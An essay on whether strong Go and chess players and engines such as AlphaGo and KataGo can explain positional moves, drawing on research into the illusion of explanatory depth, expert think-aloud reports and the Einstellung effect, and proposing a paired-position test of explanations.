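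Graepel and Wu seem to contradict each other because they are talking about different networks. AlphaGo's figure was an estimate of how likely a human was to play the move. KataGo's developers train its policy network to predict which moves its search will prefer, so a figure of 25% means roughly that the search has often preferred similar moves in similar positions.

The scoring rule that an engine uses to divide up its search shows how much the difference matters. An untried move gets a bonus of P × √N, where P is its prior and N is the total number of looks at all moves. Suppose all moves, including the untried ones, have the same average value. The engine then looks at the moves it is already examining in proportion to their priors, which leaves each with a bonus of about 1/√N. The untried move overtakes them when N reaches about 1/P.

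With KataGo's prior of 25%, that happens after about four looks. With AlphaGo's prior, it takes about 10,000 looks. By then the other moves have a bonus of about 0.01 each, so the shoulder hit would have to average about one percentage point better than them to keep getting looks. Under this simplified rule, a small lead is therefore enough if the search is long, although the constant that real engines apply to the bonus could raise the lead needed. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, an essay on the role of chance in AlphaGo's choice, infers instead that the move must have had a very high value in the search to overcome its low prior.

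Graepel is therefore probably right about AlphaGo, and his account agrees with what one of AlphaGo's programmers told Redmond in 2016. But he has a commercial interest in the wider argument. Constantin (2026) reports in *Metis Reasoning* that Graepel's new London company aims to build systems that, unlike today's language models, reason by keeping a record like AlphaGo's tree. That is a reason for caution about his conclusions on language models, but it hardly affects the figures for move 37.

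However, Graepel's account gives only limited support to explanation by variations. AlphaGo's search relied on the value network to score the positions it reached. Someone with AlphaGo's saved tree could show which replies it had searched and where each line stopped, but the learner still wouldn't know why the value network gave the position at the end of each line its score. Graepel says that AlphaGo needed both the networks and the search.

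A variation helps if its last position is easier to judge than its first. It often is, because more of the territory is settled and fewer groups are in doubt. This is less true of move 37, if Wu is right that the difficulty lies in what the resulting shapes will be worth much later. *Reasoning is not search*, an essay that works through a chess combination, also says that human reasoning doesn't resemble the search in engines such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero. A teacher using an engine's search tree would therefore have to choose a few lines from it and explain the purpose of each.

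KataGo's 25% doesn't prove that words are useless either. The network can favour the move without reading ahead, but it learned that preference from an enormous number of earlier searches. Those searches consisted of variations, which training used to adjust the network's weights but didn't store as reasons that anyone can look up. Wu says that in modern engines the networks immediately propose many of the surprising moves, and search then removes those that fail tactically. Even without search, a network may do some calculation, since researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside a chess network. A professional who has played through hundreds of variations with KataGo may likewise come to see a fifth-line shoulder hit at a glance, after forgetting the variations that first made it seem reasonable.

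## Telling a real explanation from one that only ends curiosity

Wu's worry about explaining move 37 in words was that the result might satisfy people without teaching them anything. A chess coach has shown how easily this happens. In the fourth part of *The Axiom System*, a series of posts on the chess site Lichess, the coach presents a position and recommends that White push a pawn to b4. (Chess players name a square by its column, a to h, and its row, counted from White's side.)

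The reasons sound good. Black has pawns on a5 and b5 and a rook on b8, and would like to push the b-pawn to make the rook more active. A white pawn on b4 permanently prevents that. It also fixes the black pawn on b5, where White's bishop pressures it, so the black rook has to stay and guard it. If Black captures on b4, White recaptures and opens a line for the rook on a1.

The coach then admits to having lied. The engine's four best moves don't include b4, and its first choice is a4, which attacks the b5 pawn instead of fixing it in place. The coach explains a4 just as fluently. Black's pawns, knight and queen mostly control dark squares, so White should attack on the light ones, where the b5 pawn is almost the only defender. If a4 had been bad, the coach could have explained that too, by saying that White has only two pieces developed against Black's five or so and shouldn't open the position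 yet.

Most of what readers had learned about the pieces was still true after this confession, but they couldn't tell whether those facts made b4 better than a4, which was what they needed to know. So the case for b4 was a curiosity-stopping explanation in Wu's sense.

Much of the disagreement about explaining positional judgement depends on what counts as success. If an explanation only has to satisfy the listener, the lesson on b4 succeeded until the coach confessed, and the existing commentaries on move 37 succeed too. But if the listener has to judge new positions better afterwards, nobody can tell whether an explanation succeeded just by reading it.

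The coach goes further and concludes that principles are no use for choosing between moves. On this view, a principle helps only if it changes which move a player chooses, but in any position different principles favour different moves. For example, fixing a weak pawn favoured b4, while attacking the light squares favoured a4. The coach says no further rule ranks the principles for every position, so players can't get from principles to a move and have to rely on intuition.

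The last step doesn't follow. People often weigh considerations against each other without a written ranking, and a principle that favours the better of two moves 60% of the time would help a player who was otherwise guessing. The coach also accepts that principles help complete beginners and can suggest moves worth considering. Some players say that principles also help intuition develop faster. The coach fairly replies that people usually assert this without much argument, and a test could settle the question.

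### Reasons that come after the answer

In the forum discussion *On AI vs human thinking*, a Go player called Kirby says that someone who already knows the engine's choice can accept reasons that wouldn't otherwise have convinced them, because they assume there must be some reason for it. This makes it easy to produce explanations that only end curiosity.

People who annotate finished games are similarly tempted to fit their explanations to the result, because they know who won. They can praise White's b4 for shutting down Black's play on that side if White won, or criticise it for ignoring the light squares if White lost, even though a blunder thirty moves later may have decided the game. Winners tend to play better, so an annotator who praises whatever the winner played will often be right, but the reader learns little about which of the winner's moves were good.

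In *Fake Explanations*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, describes this fault in general terms. He retells a story about a physics instructor who turned around a metal plate next to a hot radiator before the students came in, so that the side near the radiator was cool and the far side was warm. To explain this, some students suggested air currents and others strange metals, and Yudkowsky imagines one stammering something about heat conduction.

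Because of heat conduction, a student would normally expect the near side to be warmer. A student who also cites heat conduction when the near side is cooler could use it to explain anything. Yudkowsky concludes that someone who is "equally good at explaining any outcome" knows nothing about the matter.

A small calculation shows how this applies to a commentary. Suppose that half of the strange-looking moves near the centre are good, and that a commentator could truthfully say "it supports weak groups" about 90% of the good ones. If the commentator could also say it about 90% of the bad ones, a learner who hears the phrase still has only a 50% chance of being right that the move is good. If it were true of only 30% of the bad ones, the learner could conclude:

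chance that the move is good = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

A commentator's phrase about a move is informative only if the commentator couldn't have used it as easily about a bad move.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers defended the student, since heat conduction is a real mechanism described by equations. It is also part of the true answer, because heat was moving through the plate after the instructor turned it. Yudkowsky replied that the words help only people who know and use the equations, and that those people would see that the equations don't predict a warmer far side. So the same words can inform one listener and not another. "Weak light squares" may remind a grandmaster that White's bishop can land on b5 if Black answers a4 by pushing the b-pawn, while a beginner may hear only a technical phrase.

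In another essay, "Semantic Stopsigns", Yudkowsky describes words that people treat as a signal to stop thinking, and so don't ask the obvious next question. "Influence" can have this effect in Go. If a listener hears that a stone is good for its influence and feels no need to ask which part of the board it affects or roughly how many points that is worth, they have probably stopped thinking too early.

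Finding the reasons after the answer isn't a fault in itself. Bill Spight, another player in the forum discussion, recalls researchers who studied the output of an algorithm that nobody could interpret. They found a simple algorithm with only three parameters that gave the same answers to within a small margin of error. Anyone could check their explanation on further cases. Nobody could check the reasons for b4 this way, because they didn't specify the positions in which b4 would be wrong.

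### Why an empty explanation can feel complete

People can't investigate everything to the end, so they need some signal that they have thought enough. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) proposes that they often keep investigating while they feel confused and stop when they feel a sense of clarity. He presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. He cites supporting experiments in which people more readily believed a statement if it was familiar or printed in a legible font.

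Nguyen is mainly concerned with people who deliberately create false clarity, such as promoters of conspiracy theories. But he says an environment can have the same effect without anyone intending it, much as a very good pastry shop can thwart someone who is trying to eat healthily. Chess teaching may be such an environment. The Lichess coach thinks adult students want reasons for moves and prefer coaches who are good at supplying them. Such coaches do well whether or not their reasons teach the students anything.

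False clarity lasts longest where mistakes are hard to see. In Nguyen's example, a faulty theory of bridge-building leads to collapsed bridges, but a faulty moral theory has no such obvious result. Positional judgement used to be in between, since a player could lose for many reasons. Now an engine can expose a bad verdict in seconds, as it did with b4, but it doesn't check the reasons for a good one. A reader who likes a4 because of the light squares gets the same confirmation as a reader who likes it for a mistaken reason.

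In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the item worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

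The participants rated themselves again along the way. Ylikoski (2009) reports in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that their ratings dropped sharply and that many were shocked by their own ignorance. The drop was much smaller for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta. The first of these studies had only 16 participants, all Yale undergraduates, but Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, again found the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

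Part of the drop may be a statistical effect. Someone who gives an unusually high rating by mistake will tend to give a more ordinary one next time, even if they have learned nothing. Wilson points out in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that nobody had tested this possibility directly. But the same effect also pulls low ratings up, so it lowers the average only if the experimenters happened to choose items that people had overrated. It also doesn't obviously explain why ratings should fall more for zippers than for film plots.

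In one of Wilson's experiments, people explained six devices, then re-rated their understanding of those six and six others. Their ratings fell further for the devices they hadn't explained than for the ones they had. They can't have found particular gaps in explanations they never gave, so they had probably become more modest in general. Asking learners to explain a move in their own words is therefore an easy way to reduce their overconfidence, but it doesn't measure how well they can judge positions.

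Some of the causes that Keil suggests in the case of zippers would also apply to Go. People confuse what they remember with what they can see in front of them. A learner who follows a commentary with the board on the screen may feel that they know the relations between the stones when they are only looking at them. People also don't know what a finished explanation should look like, so they can't easily test themselves, and this is certainly true of move 37.

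A strong engine could make the illusion worse. Wilson describes an experiment by Sloman and Rabb in which people read about made-up phenomena and rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomena and that the information was easily accessible. Someone who knows that KataGo is always at hand may make the same mistake. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as answers from outside sources become easier to get.

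The illusion also weakens Biddulph's argument from the half-hour video about a quantum algorithm. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners are especially likely to overestimate what they have understood from explainer videos. A layman may be right to feel that they have learned something from one, but the feeling is poor evidence of how much they have learned.

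### What someone who understands can do

The philosopher Alison Hills sets a stricter standard. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* retells her example, in which a person learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong and that the reason is the suffering of farm animals. If both are true, the person now knows the reason. But if somebody asks "What about fish?", or about animals kept in better conditions, they may not know how to answer. Hills says that they don't yet understand why eating meat is wrong.

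On her account, understanding why something is so means being able to explain it, reach the conclusion when given the reason, and do the same in similar cases. Biddulph asked for much the same with move 37.

In an example from Duncan Pritchard, a fire chief tells a child that faulty wiring burned down the child's house. The child believes it but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. A beginner is in a similar position when a professional says that move 37 supported several weak groups. The statement may be true and the source reliable, but the beginner can't use it.

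Grimm replies that understanding is still just knowledge of causes, but that people can know a cause either by accepting a true statement about it or by grasping how the effect depends on it. Similarly, he says, someone can learn from a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293, or can see for themselves that the sum couldn't be anything else. Learning from an engine that a4 is best is like trusting the calculator. Grimm and Hills define understanding differently, but by either definition, a teacher has good reason to change the case and see whether the learner can follow.

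Ylikoski regards understanding as the ability to answer questions about what would happen in changed cases like these, and says that the more such questions a person can answer, the more they understand. People can show this ability by controlling a thing, predicting what it will do, or explaining it. Someone who can predict but not explain has tacit understanding. Ylikoski doesn't accept that as enough in science, where people have to state the principles they rely on, but a Go player who only wants to win might well accept it.

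Biddulph draws a related distinction in *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding*. Procedural understanding is knowing how to carry out a strategy, and causal understanding is knowing why it works. He knows that tightrope walkers have to keep their centre of gravity above the rope, but he couldn't walk one. He also knows that ibuprofen relieves pain, but he has no idea how.

People easily confuse a real explanation with one that only ends curiosity. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, a learner who asks why move 37 was good might want to know how to find such moves, or only what it achieved in that game. A commentary could explain well what the move achieved without helping the learner find others like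 it.

Biddulph thinks procedural explanations are easier to check than causal ones. A good procedural explanation lets a person solve a wide range of unseen problems without further help, and an experimenter can count how many they solve. Nobody can directly compare a causal explanation with an AI's own reasons. He expects procedural and causal explanations to converge, because a strategy that has to work in unforeseen situations is hard to teach without saying why it works. A chess novice who memorises the opening moves of the Sicilian Defence gets some benefit but will need to know their purpose once an opponent does something new.

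He also warns that an AI system may have learned rules of thumb that simply work, in which case it has no causal understanding to pass on. If Wu is right about positional judgement, KataGo's preference for move 37 could come from such rules.

### A test with paired positions

A teacher could use these ideas to test any explanation of a move. The test needs 20 pairs of nearly identical positions that don't appear in the lesson, with the move good in one position and bad in the other. To avoid arguments over tiny differences, the teacher could keep only pairs in which the engine ranks the move among the best on one board and estimates that it loses at least two points on the other. The ladder described earlier would supply a simple pair, since Black's cut at E4 works with a black stone at Q16 but fails if that stone is at R10 instead.

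The learner sees both boards, says on which one the move is good, and names the difference that decides it. The teacher should add two other differences that, according to the engine, don't affect whether the move is good, because if the boards differed in only one respect, the learner could see at once which feature mattered.

A learner who guesses will pick the right board half the time. There are 2^20 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, and the chance of getting 15 or more right is:

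(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1%

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right. Also guessing the deciding difference is harder. A guesser would get both answers right for about one pair in six, and for eight or more of the 20 pairs only about 1% of the time.

A score of 15 out of 20 pairs is good evidence that a learner isn't guessing. A lower score is weaker evidence that they have learned nothing, because the test is short.

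| Share of such pairs the learner can judge correctly | Chance of scoring 15 or more out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% |

Even a high score doesn't show that the words helped, because the learner may already have been good at this or may have picked it up from the example positions in the lesson. The teacher would need to compare learners who read the commentary with others of the same strength who studied the same examples for the same time and saw the engine's choices without commentary. Another group could read commentary as fluent as the one on b4, but with reasons made up to fit the engine's choices. If they did as well as the learners who read an expert's reasons, it would be hard to credit the content of those reasons for the high scores.

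Suppose that learners without commentary averaged 12 right and learners with it averaged 14. One person's score typically varies by about two through luck alone, so comparing one learner from each group would prove nothing. By a standard calculation, the teacher would need about 18 learners in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the learners varied much in ability.

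The learners should also rate their understanding just before the test, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did. An explanation that raised the ratings but not the scores would only have ended their curiosity. The learners should also commit to an answer before they see the engine's, since afterwards they could find reasons for either board. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study by publishing their predictions and methods in advance. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends preregistration for exposing such illusions.

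### Labels that work without a reason

The everyday language of Go can help players who don't know the reasons behind it, though a strict test might seem to rule much of it out. Players say an arrangement of stones has good shape if it is efficient and hard to attack. The usual example of bad shape is the empty triangle, three connected stones in an L around an empty point. In the open, three stones in a straight line have eight empty neighbours and an empty triangle has seven, so an opponent needs one stone fewer to capture it. Most beginners who hear that the empty triangle is bad shape never count the neighbours, but they generally play better if they avoid it.

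Good shape also saves effort because it tends to produce positions whose strengths and weaknesses a player already knows, so the player has fewer variations to read. A player can benefit from this for years without being able to explain how.

Jeff Kaufman defended labels more generally in *The Value of Learning Names* (2010), a reply to Yudkowsky. He thinks it is worth teaching children that things fall because of gravity and that magnets stick to the fridge because of magnetism, even though they can't yet predict much from it. A label gives a learner something to attach later examples to. By contrast, one player in *On AI vs human thinking* says he doesn't care much about explanations and just plays the moves. He lists many skills he has learned from engines, such as surrounding, connecting and counting, and says he sometimes wins nowadays.

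This defence is sound, and Yudkowsky's criterion doesn't really count against it. A beginner can see which moves make an empty triangle, so the label changes what they play, even if their understanding is only procedural. By contrast, "It supported several weak groups" rules out very few moves. The paired positions would show the difference, since a beginner who had learned "empty triangle" would pick the right board wherever shape decided the matter. They would go wrong where an empty triangle was the best move, and there it would help to know the reason behind the label.

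### What the test would miss

The choice of pairs favours the view that positional judgement can be explained. A pair works only if one small change reverses the verdict, and such positions are the most likely to have a short explanation. If a judgement depends on thousands of small contributions, changing one stone will rarely reverse it by two points. Move 37 had close rivals, so the teacher may have to discard the positions most like it first. A high score would show that people can learn some positional judgements from words, but it wouldn't show that they could learn the one behind move 37.

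The learner also gets a large hint, because the test specifies which move to consider. In the second game in Seoul, a player would have had to find the fifth-line shoulder hit among more than 300 legal moves. Biddulph asked to be able to find the place himself. The teacher could test this by showing a whole board and asking for a move, but a wrong answer would be harder to interpret.

A test straight after the lesson would miss benefits that take time. An explanation might not raise a learner's score that day but still direct their attention to the right part of the board over the next hundred games. The teacher could repeat the test with new pairs a few months later, after both groups had practised with an engine. If words mainly help people learn from practice, the learners who read the commentary would be further ahead of the other group than on the first day.

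## Whether strong players know the reasons for their own moves

A written explanation of a move usually starts with a strong player saying why they like it. If players can't observe their own reasons, they must look at the move afterwards, as anyone else might, and work out what could be good about it. A professional's explanation may well be correct, but in that case it is a theory about the position, and it isn't more reliable because the professional chose the move.

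People who doubt that experts know their reasons often treat three different claims as one. The table applies each claim to a player who has just made a shoulder hit.

| Claim | What the player might say | What could still help a pupil |
|---|---|---|
| The player has no access to the reason | "I looked at the board and there it was." | Experiments, such as removing a stone and asking the player again |
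| The player has access to the reason but no words for it | "Something is wrong with White's shape around here." | Pointing, diagrams and variations |
| The player has words that a weaker player can't decode | "White is thin on the right." | Examples of thin and solid positions |

A patient interviewer could get the whole explanation from a player who knows the reason for a move but lacks the words for it, but would get only guesses from a player who doesn't know the reason.

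### What players say while they think

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, himself a strong chess player, published the first large body of evidence in 1946. He gave world-class and expert players positions from games they didn't know and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. According to *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity*, grandmasters and candidate masters mentioned about the same number of moves, but the grandmasters found better ones, and sooner. Critics have since objected to de Groot's small sample, his statistics and how he picked his players, and later researchers found that stronger players do search more deeply.

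De Groot's players could report the moves they considered, the replies they expected and how they judged the resulting positions. They didn't report why the good move was among the first they considered. This suggests that players know what they calculated but not why they thought of those moves in the first place.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offer a possible explanation for why people can report only some of their thinking. In their model, people can report what they are attending to, which is held in short-term memory, where there is room for perhaps four familiar items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head briefly holds 315 (7 × 45) there, then 765, and can report both numbers, but someone adding 3 and 4 gets 7 with no steps to report. Recognising a familiar pattern is like adding 3 and 4. It takes as little as a twentieth of a second, and its intermediate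 stages never reach short-term memory. Long practice also removes steps that a beginner could have reported.

On this model, thoughts spoken during a task are also better evidence than reasons given later. Someone who speaks while thinking only has to voice what is already in mind, whereas someone who answers afterwards has to retrieve it, and fills gaps with general knowledge of how one ought to do such things. In Ericsson and Simon's example, an experimenter asks whether someone used a certain subgoal. A "yes" is weak evidence, because the person could say it without remembering anything. Mentioning the subgoal unprompted while working is stronger evidence, because that would be hard to explain if the person hadn't used it. Answers to questions about motives are the least reliable. Ericsson and Simon cite experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people identified the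 causes of their own behaviour no more accurately than onlookers did.

By this standard, most game commentary is poor evidence of how the player chose the move, because it comes afterwards and answers the question "why?". Thinking aloud during play is better evidence, and it seems to do little harm. *Memory Performance of Master Go Players*, by Burmeister, Saito and colleagues, cites earlier work by two of them in which Go players who spoke their thoughts played more slowly but no worse. Kulveit's prediction that a Go master would play worse if forced to justify every move could still be right. Ericsson and Simon expect that voicing thoughts leaves them unchanged, while having to explain them makes people attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

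Ericsson and Simon are often cited to defend what experts say about themselves, but their model supports this only for deliberate steps. It predicts that a player who recognises something at a glance has no access to the reason.

### What a strong player takes in at a glance

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon tested how much chess players take in at a glance. They showed a position for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner, who then tried to rebuild it from memory. The master correctly placed about 16 of the roughly 25 pieces in positions from real games, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the others. Gobet and Simon later pooled results from more players and found that masters have a small advantage on random positions too, but a far larger one on real positions.

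Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembers groups of pieces, which they called chunks, rather than single pieces. They identified the groups by timing the master's placements. The master put down several pieces in quick succession, paused for more than about two seconds, and put down several more. Pieces placed in the same burst tended to stand close together and to defend or attack one another.

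Strong players remember more than a handful of chunks could hold, so Gobet and Simon extended the theory in 1996. They proposed that chunks a player meets very often grow into templates. A template has a fixed core, such as the usual pawn structure from a certain opening, and slots for what varies, such as a bishop's square. Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second. The template also gives the player typical plans and moves, which would explain how a good move can come to mind before any calculation.

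Nobody asked the master to describe his chunks, so these experiments don't show that he couldn't have. They fit better with the claim that players lack words for the patterns they see. If a master knows 50,000 patterns, a common estimate, most of them can't have names. The beginner's score also shows why a pupil may struggle to follow a master's explanation. "Black's kingside is weak" may refer to something the master sees as one familiar unit and the beginner sees as seven separate pieces.

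The theory fits Go less well. According to Burmeister and colleagues, Judith Reitman tried to repeat the work with Go and found overlapping clusters, so one stone can belong to several groups. Burmeister and colleagues tested three strong amateurs, an 8-dan and two 6-dans, who watched the opening moves of professional games appear in quick succession and then replayed them in order. The 8-dan said he had turned the moves into a story, and one of the 6-dans said he remembered what the players had been thinking. Both gave these accounts afterwards, but one of the 8-dan's mistakes supports his. A move that surprised him made him misplace the move just before it, which suggests that he had been expecting something else. Strong Go players seem able to state the meaning of at least some of what they take in quickly.

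*Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) tested how well players judge positions, rather than how well they recall them. In the study, 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, saw 56 positions for five seconds each. They rated each position on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White, and the researchers compared their ratings with an engine's.

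| Group | Average rating | Average error, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 2106 | 1.58 |
| Masters | 2314 | 1.52 |
| International players | 2486 | 1.39 |
| World-class players | 2691 | 1.17 |

The ratings are Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, on which beginners score below 1000 and grandmasters above 2500. Differences in rating accounted for 44% of the variation in error. Chassy and colleagues take this as support for the idea that players grasp the whole position rapidly. They argue that the players can't have used the textbook criteria, such as king safety, pawn structure and space, because just counting the pieces aloud would take more than five seconds.

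That argument is weak, since a player can notice an exposed king without reciting a list. The errors are also large. Each of the seven answers was correct for eight of the positions, so someone who said "equal" every time would have been off by about 1.7 steps on average. Candidate masters did only slightly better than that. A five-second impression contains some information about the position, and more in stronger players, but it is much cruder than the judgement a player reaches over several minutes. All groups also did worse when there were more pieces on the board, which suggests that players build up the impression from parts. This counts against the Dreyfus brothers' idea that experts grasp the whole at once. If the judgement has parts, somebody might be able to name them, though the experiment doesn't show that the players could.

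### Looking for a better move without looking

Players are sometimes wrong about their own thinking. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked the eyes of expert chess players as they looked for the shortest win in a position with two winning solutions. One was the smothered mate, a well-known sequence that took five moves here and ends with a knight checkmating a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three. The players soon saw the smothered mate and said they then looked for something quicker, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate.

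None of these players, who were candidate masters, found the shorter win. Another group of the same strength saw the position with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and all of them found it. The researchers' later review, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, gives results by playing strength from a companion experiment. (Einstellung is the psychologists' term for a familiar idea that blocks a better one.)

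| Playing strength | Found the short win with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | – | 63% |
| Class B | – | 13% |
| Class C (average players) | – | 0% |

The three weaker groups saw only the second version. When the familiar idea was available, international masters did about as well as Class A players did without it. Class A players are rated about 600 points lower, and a player that much weaker than their opponent can expect to score about 3%.

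Eye movements alone wouldn't be conclusive, because a person can look at one square while thinking about another. But the players also missed a win that they found easily once the distraction was gone. This is the best evidence in chess that experts are unaware of something important about their own thinking, in this case what was steering their attention. They still knew why the smothered mate worked and could have shown it move by move.

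Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, confirmed the result with new positions and found a limit to it. When the familiar-looking move was a blunder, every expert avoided it and gradually looked elsewhere. When it was second best, eight experts chose it. Asked afterwards for their reasons, two of the eight had not ruled out that the move forced mate, which it didn't. The others said it improved White's position, for instance by giving the queen more room. Most of these reasons were sensible, but a pupil could not learn from any of them why the player had missed the better move.

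The English grandmaster Luke McShane describes the same experience in The Spectator's *Bot moves* (2023). In a league game he considered a rook move and saw that White would have to move an attacked bishop in reply. He spent about 20 minutes going through squares the bishop could move to and found an answer to each one he considered. He never thought of b5, a natural square from which the bishop would also pin the knight he was relying on. His opponent played it and left McShane in a desperate position, although the game ended in a draw. McShane can reproduce all the variations he calculated but has no idea why he missed b5.

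Something similar may have happened with move 37. Professionals in 2016 could explain why the ordinary moves were attractive, but few could have said why P10 was not among their candidate moves, because they had probably overlooked it rather than considered and rejected it.

### Choosing a move within a second

Professional players of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, often say that the best move comes to them "intuitively", according to a 2011 paper in *Science* by Xiaohong Wan and colleagues, quoted by HealthDay. Wan's group, at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute, scanned the brains of professionals and amateurs while they solved checkmate puzzles. The players had one second to pick the first move. A full solution took 7 to 15 moves, according to *The Neural System of Postdecision Evaluation in Rostral Frontal Cortex*, a later paper on the same experiments, so nobody had time to work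 it out.

The quick choice activated the head of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain involved in habits and automatic behaviour, much more reliably in professionals than in amateurs. When players had up to eight seconds to search for the solution, the caudate did not activate, as the neuroscientist Christof Koch recounts in Scientific American's *Intuition May Reveal Where Expertise Resides in the Brain*. The precuneus, an area at the back of the brain, responded when professionals looked at realistic positions. RIKEN's *Researchers uncover neural origins of expert intuition* (2011) reports that its activity rose and fell with the caudate's while professionals chose their moves.

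Wan's group then trained beginners on a simplified form of shogi for 15 weeks. Their caudate activity rose as they improved, and the people who had learned most showed the strongest signal. Koch points out that this is still a correlation, since nobody has switched the caudate off to see whether the quick moves disappear.

These experiments make it likely that quick and slow choices rely on partly different processes, and that practice builds the quick one. They don't show that players lack access to the quick process, because a brain scan can't reveal what a person is able to report. The one-second limit is better evidence that players lack this access. A professional who picks the right first move of an 11-move mate in a second can't have picked it because of the variation that proves it right. Given a minute, the same professional can read out the mate and show the pupil why the move works.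 That reason is correct and complete, even though the professional reconstructed it afterwards. A player who tries to reconstruct the reason for a positional judgement has no such variation to find.

### How often thinking changes the first choice

If strong players played the first move that came to mind, their spoken reasons could have little to do with the choice. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts’ superior tactical decision-making*. They had chess players think aloud for up to five minutes about each tactical position, then used an engine to compare the first move each player mentioned with the move they finally chose.

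The players' final moves were better than their first ones, both for the stronger players (average rating 2194) and for the weaker ones (1836), and the gain was larger in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first move 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in difficult ones. When they switched, something that happened during those minutes had changed their minds. Much of it was calculation that they spoke aloud as they did it, the kind of report Ericsson and Simon trust most.

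Chassy and colleagues object that the first move a player mentions isn't purely intuitive, because players spend a while taking in a position before they propose anything. In de Groot's sample, they spent about three minutes doing this. If the objection is right, Moxley and colleagues compared an early result of thinking with a later one, and an instant choice might have been even worse. The objection therefore casts more doubt on their measure of intuition than on their finding that thinking helps.

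Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared 20 grandmasters' slow games, at about three minutes a move, with their games against the same opponents at about 7.5 seconds a move. In the fast games, the share of moves that the engine Fritz could improve on rose from 20% to 27%, and the average loss per move rose from 0.20 to 0.38 of a pawn. In world championship games, moves that took less than a minute were on average better than slower ones, presumably because the players moved quickly when the choice was easy. Just before the deadline for the 40th move, however, the players had to hurry and their quick moves became much worse.

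Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, gave 92 players, most of them below master strength, 15 seconds to pick a move, 45 seconds to list others and four minutes to decide. The players stayed with their first move in only 37% of cases, and their first ideas weren't reliably better than their later ones. The study repeated a 34-player experiment by Medvegy and colleagues, *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), in which the first idea did tend to be the best and extra time didn't improve the masters' moves. The result for masters conflicts with the findings of Moxley and colleagues and with the grandmasters' games, and it came from a small group, so the larger bodies of evidence deserve more weight.

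In a study by Raab and colleagues, players kept their first choice of move in 47% of strategic positions, which call for long-term planning, and in 28% of tactical ones. The study used only two positions of each kind, so the difference may be due to the particular positions. But we would also expect it if calculation, the part of thinking that players can report best, changes fewer choices in strategic positions.

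Players also don't spend all their thinking time reasoning in words. As Dreyfus and Rousse pointed out, they may use intuition to judge the positions at the end of their calculations, so extra minutes give them more steps to report but also more snap judgements. These experiments refute the idea that strong players have no access to any of their reasons, but they don't show how much of the thinking behind a quiet positional choice a player can observe.

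### What experts leave out when they teach

Writers on training often say that experts omit about 70% of what a learner needs. One source of the figure is a study of surgeons at the University of Southern California in 2010. Researchers videotaped three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut into the windpipe. They then interviewed the experts using cognitive task analysis, a structured method that covers every step and decision of a task. Interviews with three other surgeons helped produce a full list of steps, and the researchers checked each lesson against it. The teachers had left out roughly 70% of the decisions and the background knowledge, and about half of the physical steps.

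The 70% figure covers only knowledge that surgeons can put into words, because every item on the list came from interviews. The teachers probably left steps out because practice had made those steps so automatic that they no longer thought to mention them. The figure is therefore no evidence that expert knowledge is beyond words. If anything, it is encouraging, because a good interviewer can recover much of what a lesson omits.

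The number doesn't carry over to Go or chess, because it comes from three teachers and one procedure whose steps can be listed and counted. Chess teachers may well skip a comparable share of an endgame technique, such as checkmating with a bishop and knight, because it is a similar kind of procedure. But there is no agreed list of the considerations behind a judgement that White is slightly better. Researchers could ask ten professionals to list every consideration in a position, combine the lists and count how many of those considerations a published commentary mentions. The count would be useful, but it would still leave out any consideration that none of the ten could put into words.

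### Words that a weaker player can't use

The claim about decoding is the least tested, although it is probably the most familiar to teachers. Ericsson and Simon cite older work showing that people describe things for their own use in private shorthand, and that finding terms another person will understand takes extra effort. A commentator who has spent years among strong players may not notice which terms are shorthand.

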